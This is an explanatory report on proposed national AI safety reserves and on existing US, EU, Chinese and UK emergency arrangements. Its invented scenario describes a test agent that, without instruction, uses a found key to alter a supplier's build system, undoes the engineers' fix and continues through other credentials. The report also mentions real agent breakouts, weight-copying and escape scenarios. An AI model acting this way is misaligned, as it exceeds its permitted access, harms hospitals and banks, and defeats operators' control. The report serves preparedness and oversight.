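# National AI Safety Reserves: Standing Bodies and Funds for AI Emergencies

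## What a national AI safety reserve would be

A national AI safety reserve is the people, money, equipment and legal powers that a state keeps ready for an emergency caused by artificial intelligence. The term describes an idea, not an existing agency. No country appears to have all four parts, though several have pieces, such as an office that tests AI models, a team that helps hacked power companies, or a law that requires developers to report accidents.

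The reserve would have a standing body, a permanently staffed organisation that leads or coordinates the response to an emergency. Surge staff would support it. These are outside experts whom the government has already vetted and can call in for a short time. The money would be held in a fund with a trigger, a condition set in advance that releases it without a new political decision. Some designs add a backstop, a government promise to cover losses above what private parties or insurers can bear.

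Equipment means whatever responders would otherwise have to buy during the crisis. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions "fly-away kits", the packed gear that an incident team takes to a site (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). A less obvious item is computing capacity. SANS, a security training institute, asks defenders in a readiness questionnaire whether they could switch to capacity of their own if their AI provider refused to process the evidence during an incident.

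Legal powers are probably the hardest part to improvise. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard US guide, advises every organisation to write down who may confiscate, disconnect or shut down its equipment. It also recommends that contracts specify what an outside service provider may switch off on a customer's behalf. This authority applies only within the organisation and its contracts, and extending it further requires a law.

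The main reason for a government to keep all this ready is that assembling it during an emergency takes time. In May 2026 a reporter told the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps infrastructure operators with cyber incidents, that keys to its own cloud systems were in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine warning emails from the researcher who found the keys had gone unanswered. CISA had no playbook, or written list of steps, for a cloud incident and had to write one during it. Replacing the keys then took longer than expected because CISA's systems connect to those of so many partners. This is a single case and did not involve AI, but it happened to the agency that other organisations call for help.

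### An invented emergency, hour by hour

A national-scale AI incident is an event that AI causes or drives, and whose harm crosses sectors or exceeds what the developer, the victim and the ordinary regulator can handle. Severe harm alone doesn't make an incident national-scale. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice may do a lot of damage, but its developer can withdraw it the same day. A small fault could be much harder to deal with, especially in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, payments, health care and communications, whose failure endangers life or the economy.

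In the following invented example, a software supplier runs the sign-in service that staff at sixty hospitals and a dozen banks use to open their systems. Elsewhere, an AI developer is testing an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

At 02:00 the agent, assigned to speed up some test code, comes across a working access key and uses it to enter the build system where the supplier assembles software updates. It changes one setting there, and its test runs faster. Nobody told it to do this. The supplier's next automatic update carries the change to customers.

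By 03:00, night staff at twenty hospitals cannot open patient records and have switched to paper. Several banks cannot release overnight payments. The hospitals and banks all call the supplier, whose engineers suspect a bug of their own and restore the old setting. The agent's test slows down again, so the agent reverses their change.

At 05:00 the engineers notice the second change and conclude that a human intruder is in the system. They call the national cyber agency and cut off the affected server, which is the right move against most intruders. But the agent holds keys to other services and carries on from those. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

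The supplier traces the traffic to the developer at 07:00 and writes to the address on the developer's website. A duty engineer reads the message at 08:30, and the developer's managers stop the test within minutes. The developer can halt its agent, cancel its own credentials and hand over the logs, but it has no right to search the supplier's machines for scheduled jobs the agent left behind, and no say over what the hospitals do.

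By 10:00 each regulator can act on only part of the problem. The bank supervisor can instruct the banks, and the health ministry can divert ambulances. An AI regulator, if the country has one, can demand an explanation from the developer and perhaps fine it next year. None of them can give orders to the supplier, because it is not a bank, a hospital or an AI developer. The gap would be smaller in a country whose bank supervisor also oversees large technology suppliers. The supplier now wants to shut down the whole sign-in service for twelve hours and rebuild it from a clean copy, which would cut off the forty hospitals that still work.

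Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises companies to settle this kind of question beforehand by working out what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing. That is good advice for a company's own business, but the supplier in the example cannot weigh intensive care wards against a country's payments, and would have no authority to impose its answer if it could.

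The rebuild starts in the evening, and every customer has to replace its keys. The large banks have engineers to do this, but the small hospitals don't, and the supplier's insurer has not yet decided whether it will pay. At this point the country lacks a few dozen vetted engineers at twenty sites, spare machines, cash that arrives before the insurer decides, and someone with the legal authority to decide which customers are restored first.

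### The stages of a response, and why a report is not one

Incident response has six stages: preparing for an incident, detecting it, containing it, removing its cause, restoring service and learning from it. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading before removing its cause, and people often mistake it for the end of the response. In the example, the developer contains the agent at 08:30, but the cause (a live key and perhaps some leftover jobs) is still there, and recovery hasn't begun.

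NIST used to draw the stages of incident response as a circle, with a separate team working through them for each incident. Nelson and colleagues say they dropped that model because incidents were once rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. In their newer model, preparation is part of everyday risk management, and responders share lessons as soon as they have them. Longer recoveries matter for a reserve because experts who can spare only a weekend would leave before most of the recovery was done.

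AI may strain the scheme further. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the NIST report on the May workshop, which warns that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants feared that agent failures would unfold faster than people can react. The learning stage is also harder, according to ExecutiveGov's account, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what went wrong. These are the judgements of some 400 practitioners and officials. Their reasoning is easy to follow, but measurements would be stronger evidence.

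Incident reporting, unlike response, means telling a designated authority that something has happened. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the same workshop, compares the two. Reporting goes one way, typically from industry to an authority, after the event and within a fixed period, for the purpose of oversight. Response happens in real time and goes in several directions among the internal teams and the affected parties. The slides separate both from information sharing, the continuous exchange of knowledge about threats and weaknesses, which doesn't depend on an incident. They list as a pitfall the assumption that a duty to report can substitute for an ability to respond.

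Lawmakers have so far concentrated on incident reporting. The Future Society, a policy organisation that campaigns for emergency preparedness, notes that California, New York and the EU now require AI incident reports, while no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In the example, reports might help an official notice by mid-morning that twenty hospitals and several banks have the same problem, but they would not get the hospitals' computer systems working again.

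### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency gave events like the invented one an official name, defining the "SI control incident" in ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. SI stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered US agencies on 29 September 2026 to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The reason, according to the White House fact sheet in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, is that the new name conveys the technology's true capabilities. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute and for now gives the new term the legal meaning of the old one, so an SI control incident is an AI control incident.

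Under the definition, as the National Law Review sets it out, an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions without instruction, and those actions compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

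They contrast this with a cybersecurity incident under US law, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, along with violations of law or security policy. The AI system is the source of an AI control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as in the invented example, where the developer has a control incident and the supplier has a cybersecurity incident that looks like any other break-in. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for instance when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or operates a physical machine in a way its operator had ruled out.

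The hardest part of the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor, in the agencies' phrase, "any adversarial source" directed the action. This excludes prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the agent then treats as a command, and models with a deliberately built backdoor. If a criminal had left a line in the repository telling the agent to take the key, the hospitals would be in the same trouble, but the event would fall outside the definition.

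In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot and complains that the guidance addresses only the organisations running the agents. Mitiga has a commercial interest in victims who want help. The complaint seems right about victims but a little unfair to the agencies, who were writing for developers. A developer needs to know whether its agent departed from the task by itself, because the repair is different if an attacker steered it. But the definition would make a poor trigger for a reserve. At 05:00 nobody in the example could have said whether the agent was following instructions, and finding out might take weeks of log analysis. A trigger based on harm, such as the number of hospitals without records, could be used without knowing this.

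### Accident, misuse and loss of control

The cause does matter once help is on its way, because it determines whom the responders can work with. Raunak, of NIST's information technology laboratory, and Cihon, of its AI centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), separate attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, from AI-induced incidents, in which the use or failure of AI does the harm. They divide AI-induced incidents into misuse and malfunction.

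Malfunctions are accidents, such as hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, and reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers meant. Because nobody intended the harm, the developer is normally on the responders' side and has the best information. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm. Raunak and Cihon mention a state that runs a hacking operation through several accounts with an AI provider. The developer can close the accounts, but the attacker will open others, so police and intelligence services have to get involved.

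Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. An AI control incident is much smaller, and an operator who can still stop the process can usually end it. An incident could grow into loss of control if the agent got a copy of itself running on machines its operator doesn't know about. The operator could then shut down only the original. Responders would have to find the copies and cut off their computing power and network access, on equipment belonging to people who may not know they are hosting them. This is presumably why the agencies single out the copying of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and unmonitored running of the model as channels to watch.

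### What evidence there can be

No national AI safety reserve exists yet, so the case for one has to rely on evidence about other things. Laws and plans show what officials may do and have promised to do, but not whether anyone would respond to an emergency outside working hours. Design proposals describe the options and the reasons for them, but they are untested.

Tests on simulated networks can measure what an agent can do and how quickly, but they leave out many of the complications of real networks. Real incidents include those complications, but outsiders learn about the incidents largely from the developers. Mitiga's executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the likely number above 80 based on a personal tally. Both figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

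The better evidence on how institutions behave under strain comes from outside AI, in past outages and the records of existing emergency bodies and funds. Planners can learn from an outage how long a hospital can manage on paper, even if the cause was mundane, and from an old disaster fund how fast public money moves. These sources offer little guidance on containing an AI agent that regains access by another route. Crisis exercises can at least have real organisations respond to a simulated AI failure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* did so, and in its second exercise AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook. Exercises are an inexpensive way to find unclear authority and missing contacts, but the organisers decide what the agent does next.

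Cost estimates are the least reliable, because they multiply a guess about how likely a disaster is by a guess about how much damage it would do. Analysts can still run the calculation in reverse to find how likely the disaster would have to be for the reserve to pay for itself.

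## Laws, plans and offices that exist today

Between July 2025 and December 2026, the US government produced a plan, two executive orders, a national security memorandum, an agreement with six companies and a list of recommended practices that bear on AI emergencies. It also set up at least three new groups. Most of this work concerns agencies testing models and patching software before an incident, or developers having to report one in the hours afterward. Much less of it concerns the response itself. China has written fewer documents specifically about AI emergencies, but it has placed AI inside a general emergency system that already has a chain of command.

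### US preparations before an incident

Federal policy starts with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to ExecutiveGov, called on NIST to add AI incident response to responders' existing doctrine, best practices and team capabilities. This is a sensible start, since an AI incident may look like an ordinary computer break-in for its first few hours, but it leaves open who takes charge if the incident turns out to be something else.

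Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with software flaws. New AI models can find such flaws in large numbers, and officials worry that attackers will use them against banks, hospitals and energy networks. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, checks whether reported flaws are real, and helps decide which repairs come first and how patches reach users. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

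In mid-July, the White House announced a coordination group of AI developers and providers of essential services, which appears to be the clearinghouse under another name. Its members tell each other about flaws they have found so that they don't duplicate work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the group includes developers of open-source models but didn't specify which developers had joined.

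Patching is valuable because a repaired flaw can't be used to start an emergency. But it would not have helped the sign-in supplier in the invented example, because the agent used a working key and the clearinghouse would have had no flaw to repair.

The order also instructs CISA to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. These organisations would struggle most to rebuild after an incident. But CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so a rural hospital's participation is voluntary, and it has to find the time and staff to accept the help.

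Under a separate part of the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. This could let emergency responders study a model before they have to contain it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It adds that storing sensitive model details on federal systems could attract attackers.

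The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a licensing or pre-approval requirement. Yet according to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently get a developer to withdraw a model, but it is much less clear what legal authority it would use in an emergency or what would happen if the company refused.

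The order provides no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. The budget office had 30 days to look for grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding flaws. Such grants may prevent some incidents, but they can't pay for engineers during an incident.

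A second document from June may contain something closer to a reserve. NSPM-11 is a presidential memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence services. According to a news digest item, AI Brief's *White House orders faster AI adoption across national security agencies* (2026), it calls for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. If so, the US has at least ordered the creation of surge staff, although probably for the national security agencies' own use of AI and not for hospitals. The evidence is thin, as the Congressional Research Service's summary of the memorandum does not mention such a reserve and describes joint work with industry on data centre security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days so that AI systems respect the chain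 of command.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promise four layers of control over their most capable models, known as frontier models. Internal controls monitor the model during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, as models at three of the six had already done during testing.

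The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so six auditors could apply six standards. All four layers concern a company's control over its own models, and none covers help for outside victims.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

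At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat. This was a minor agenda item, but an emergency body also has to issue joint public statements about how worried people should be, usually with less time to write them.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is the nearest thing the US has to a lead body for AI emergencies. Its four leaders all have other demanding jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael is the defence under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the Force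 coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public, and reports directly to the President and his chief of staff.

Direct access to the President could matter a great deal in an emergency, because somebody has to settle disputes between departments. In the invented example, it might have led to a decision about the twelve-hour shutdown by lunchtime. But the Force is a committee, and its announced remit includes no duty desk, response team or equipment. Reporting to the President also does not give a committee legal authority over a private software supplier.

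The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to make its recommendations. It also agreed to commission a separate risk report from the President's science advisers. The report is to cover threats to computer networks and essential services, biological dangers, technology with both civilian and military uses, and how to control models and hold someone responsible for them. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

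Michael's assignment is the most relevant to a reserve. He is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Officials have been inconsistent about whether companies must use it. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites a statement to Axios in which the Force called reporting a national security duty and not a voluntary step. The article mentions no penalty and no way of checking compliance. A few days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

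A duty without a penalty may be enough to sway six companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House. It would probably have less effect on a foreign developer, or on a small one that never signed the accord.

Clayton also said that after Anthropic's test agents submitted visa applications through a State Department website, officials told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and stop it from happening again. This improvised incident response may be enough for a small event, but it depends on the developer having engineers to spare and the victim being willing to let them in. In the invented example, the developer might have had to assist sixty hospitals at once after the supplier's failure.

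The Force intends to rely on existing laws for enforcement. Kupor said in October that officials would not wait for companies to certify their own work, and suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify and prosecute (from MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He named the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission as partners. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts doubt this will be easy, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Even where these laws apply, prosecution comes long after the emergency is over.

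The same article says that the Force wants to secure "federal contingency funding for algorithmic mitigation". If this means emergency money, as it seems to, it is the only sign of any in the federal plans. The article paraphrases an interview and gives no amount, source or trigger for the funding, so it is weak evidence.

The Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and fraudsters. It therefore deals with misuse of AI, and would not cover an agent that goes wrong with no criminal behind it or the invented emergency.

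### The ten practices

The most practical US document for somebody facing an incident is the list that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. It draws on established guidance for cyber incidents and on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Law Review goes through the ten practices, which in plain words are roughly these:

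1. Build technical controls. Give each agent only the access its task needs, use machines that engineers discard afterwards, and route all network traffic through a monitored gateway with a list of approved addresses. Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.
2. Prepare the organisation. Hold drills, score incidents by severity, open a channel through which outsiders can report problems, and start a run only once leaders have accepted its risks.
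3. Watch for unexpected activity in the model's reasoning and outputs, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Place canaries, a kind of tripwire, to catch agents that have left their permitted area.
4. Test and protect the monitors. An agent must not be able to alter the logs, and its outputs may contain attacks on the system that reads them.
5. Preserve evidence, including model weights, intermediate versions, logs and the actions that controls rejected. Have people verify the key facts, and cross-check with models from a different family.
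6. Shut the activity down. Stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, cancel every credential the agent accessed, and remove back doors and hidden communication channels.
7. Confirm containment before restarting, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. After an incident in training, choose a recovery method that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time.
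8. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders.
9. Notify the government. Legally required reports come first, followed by voluntary details of incidents and near-misses for CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre.
10. Share information with the public when and where the rules require it.

Some of these practices would have helped in the invented example. A staffed channel for outside reports could have cut the developer's delay in reading the supplier's message from ninety minutes to a few. The supplier's engineers would have learned from the transcripts in the eighth practice which keys the agent held and which jobs it had left running, so they might have avoided rebuilding the whole service. But most of the benefit depends on the developer's preparation, so the list does very little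 for a victim if the developer ignored it or is still unknown.

The National Law Review expects the practices, though voluntary, to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This is plausible, and insurers may well enforce the list before any agency does.

### State reporting laws

Developers have firmer duties under state law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours to an authority that can act on it, and other critical incidents within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers must report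 safety incidents within 72 hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws with Chinese and European rules and argues that California's deadline enables the state to mount a rapid response. A rapid response also requires the state to have responders to send. The paper adds that only Congress can generally override such state laws, despite a presidential order of December 2025 on the subject.

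### The European Union

Unlike the US order, the EU's AI Act contains an explicit power over models. This power applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

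A market recall under Article 93 would be valuable if a dangerous capability came to light in a model already on sale. It is less suited to the first hours of an emergency, because the Commission would normally need an evaluation to justify it. A recall also would not affect copies running on other people's machines, or an agent that its developer is still testing in-house, as in the invented example. Article 93 gives the Commission power over the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it to order a sign-in supplier to restore hospitals before banks.

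The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets the deadlines. According to Zhang and colleagues, these are two days for "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, with different deadlines for other harms. Providers that don't sign the code must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies slightly less likely to delay reporting while they get legal advice.

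The word "irreversible" may be hard to apply. If sixty hospitals lost their records for a day and then recovered them, the disruption would be serious but arguably reversible. A cautious provider would report it under the shortest deadline anyway, but another could spend the first two days deciding which deadline applied.

Under the code, providers should define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might go beyond the highest tier. Authorities could use those estimates to plan which specialists and equipment they will need in a year. During an incident, member states can get help from their own cyber agencies and the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private response firms that is not specific to AI.

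### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and failures of network data security. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list covers areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later Xi Jinping called on the country to establish technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

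The mention in the list matters because the plan is part of a system, called "One Plan, Three Systems", that China has used since the early 2000s. The "one plan" refers to the written emergency plans that each level of government keeps. The three systems cover organisation (who is in charge at each level), working procedures and law. Chinese authorities have applied this framework to natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues credit it with clear responsibilities and rapid mobilisation of resources.

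The legal basis is the Emergency Response Law, which divides an emergency into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. It also allows governments to requisition private property, with compensation, so an official who needed a cloud company's spare servers would have a legal way to obtain them. Because the plan now names AI security, that official could spend less time arguing about whether an AI failure counts as an emergency.

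The instructions written specifically for AI are much less extensive. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines for emergencies at generative AI services, which produce text, images or code. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the same four phases as the law. The incidents covered include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and the guidelines recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Because they are written for providers of AI services, a company that runs a chatbot could use them directly, but they would probably be less useful to a power company with an unknown AI agent on its network.

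Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese rules still aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that mechanisms for emergency preparedness remain underdeveloped. They propose frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards once its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Such policies belong to the first two phases of the law. The researchers compare their focus to caring more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. A reserve, like a fire escape, is mostly for use once an emergency has begun, so the paper offers limited help on how the response phase would work.

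The paper defines an AI catastrophe as an event that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and describes this as consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disaster relief. This threshold could serve as a harm-based trigger, but it is so high that the invented emergency might never reach it.

### General emergency law in the United Kingdom

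A country can also have emergency powers that cover AI without mentioning it. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency by its consequences. An event can qualify if, for example, it threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting health services, communications or supplies of money or energy. If existing laws are not enough, ministers can make temporary regulations, which may allow the government to requisition property. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and much sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them.

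In the invented example, the failures at hospitals and banks could plausibly have met this definition by mid-morning, before anyone knew that an AI agent was involved. Ministers could then have used these powers to decide who came first in the rebuild, but they might not have done so. In the Covid-19 pandemic, they relied on other legislation instead.

The UK assigns a lead department to each type of emergency. For AI the obvious candidate is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI Security Institute, but an incident that looked like a hack would start with the National Cyber Security Centre, and one that closed hospitals would soon involve the health department. The institute has staff who understand frontier models, but its main work is testing them, and expertise alone does not make it a round-the-clock response team. Australia, which announced a safety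 institute in November 2025, will face the same problem.

### An index of 24 countries

The widest comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, one of which covers emergency response. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote it, with a co-leader from Cambridge and contributors from many companies.

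For that indicator, the researchers looked for six things: an emergency plan that covers AI, arrangements for coordination between agencies, an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, a response to a real AI incident since 2024, a review or improvement after an incident, and a record of recovery or verified repairs. They then placed each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D.

A country with only a plan is in tier C. Tier B requires a plan and either coordination, an exercise or a real response. Tier A requires a plan, experience from an exercise or a real incident, and at least one of coordination, review and recovery. Tier S requires a plan, a review, experience from an exercise or a real incident, and either coordination or recovery.

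About 40% of the countries, or ten of the 24, reached tier S or A. Sixteen reached those tiers for monitoring AI risks, but only six for reporting incidents and near-misses, and seven for sharing information and holding exercises across borders. Governments seem to have found it easier to set up offices that monitor AI risks than arrangements for dealing with emergencies.

The ten countries' score is limited evidence that they are prepared for an AI emergency, because none of the six items measures money, the number of responders or the power to give orders to a company. A government could reach the top tier with a written plan, a coordination committee, one small exercise and a review of a minor incident. The criteria do not cover how quickly anyone responded or whether the exercise led to changes.

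The results could also be too low for some countries, because the researchers used only public information and governments may keep emergency plans secret. They acknowledge that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. They exclude military uses of AI and publish no overall scores or rankings. Their cut-off date was 31 August 2026, so the accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the ten practices came too late to be included. Including them would probably improve the US results on reporting and coordination more than on response.

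The table below compares the arrangements by the parts a reserve would need. "Missing" means what a responder would lack in an emergency like the hypothetical one.

| Jurisdiction | Who would lead | What triggers action | Powers and money | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates; CISA, the NSA and CAISSI have the technical roles | No fixed trigger; developers' reports and presidential decisions | Existing criminal and civil law, voluntary agreements, existing budgets; contingency funding only an aim | A permanent response team, a fund, and clear authority over suppliers and victims |
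| California and New York | State authorities that receive reports | A reportable incident, with deadlines of 24 hours (imminent danger) or 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents | A response that follows automatically from a report |
| European Union | The Commission for general-purpose models; member states for the emergency on the ground | A serious incident, or evidence of a serious risk from a model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, and fines; a general cyber reserve | Fast powers over an agent in testing, and over suppliers that do not provide the model |
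| China | The State Council and lower levels of government, under the general emergency system | An emergency under the national plan, which names AI security | Mobilisation of resources and requisition of property | Detailed response plans for AI beyond guidance to service providers |
| United Kingdom | A lead department, probably Science, Innovation and Technology | Serious damage to human welfare, whatever the cause | Temporary emergency regulations, including requisition | A response team for AI and an agreed division of work between departments |

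## Proposals for a standing body: its tasks and powers

Since 2024, researchers, think tanks and one AI developer have proposed ways to fill some of these gaps, mostly in the United States. Nobody has set up any of the bodies they describe, so the proposals are useful mainly for their reasoning and for what they leave out.

An early example, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), examines how the federal government would detect three hypothetical emergencies and what it could do about each. In one, an AI system escapes human control. In another, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

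In the paper's escape scenario, a company lets a new model do much of its AI research, which then goes about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure systems, and the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. A few employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. Officials have heard of the danger but rank it below misuse and competition with China. One of the remedies the paper proposes is a simple hotline, staffed by people who would recognise such an emergency.

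Wasil and colleagues chose three plausible scenarios but did not estimate how likely they were. Each would need a different response. The developer might still be able to switch off an escaping AI system, but it could not reach a stolen copy in another country, and the response to a biological attack would fall mostly to doctors. The paper proposes an AI emergency response unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the President's security advisers. The closest precedent the paper cites is the White House office for pandemic preparedness.

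### What the body would do

The proposals are most detailed on watching for threats. Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview employees at AI companies regularly, and auditors to work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, calls this task situational awareness. It is one of three capacities CNAS wants the government to build, along with agile policymaking (changing the rules quickly as threats change) and incident response. CNAS recommends protecting whistleblowers and preparing a plan to make testing and information sharing mandatory if voluntary arrangements fail.

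Governments currently depend on tests before a model's release and on developers' own monitoring, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. Outsiders check little of this, and a model may behave differently in a test. Open-source models are even harder to monitor, because people can run and modify them unobserved. An inspector at the original developer would see none of that activity, which is one reason to track computing resources as well, as the report recommends.

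Somebody then has to verify each report. In the invented emergency, the supplier's engineers first suspected a bug of their own and then a human intruder, and were wrong both times. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the most concrete proposal for verification. It would enlarge CAISI into a "CAISI+" with its own secure computing facility, where staff could run and test a developer's model. The memo cites an estimate that this would take only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training one large model. But the facility would have to withstand attacks by foreign states, since a successful intruder could steal every model inside.

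Such a facility could confirm that a model is capable of what a report describes. It would be less useful for establishing what an agent did on a supplier's server, because responders would need the logs and people who can read them.

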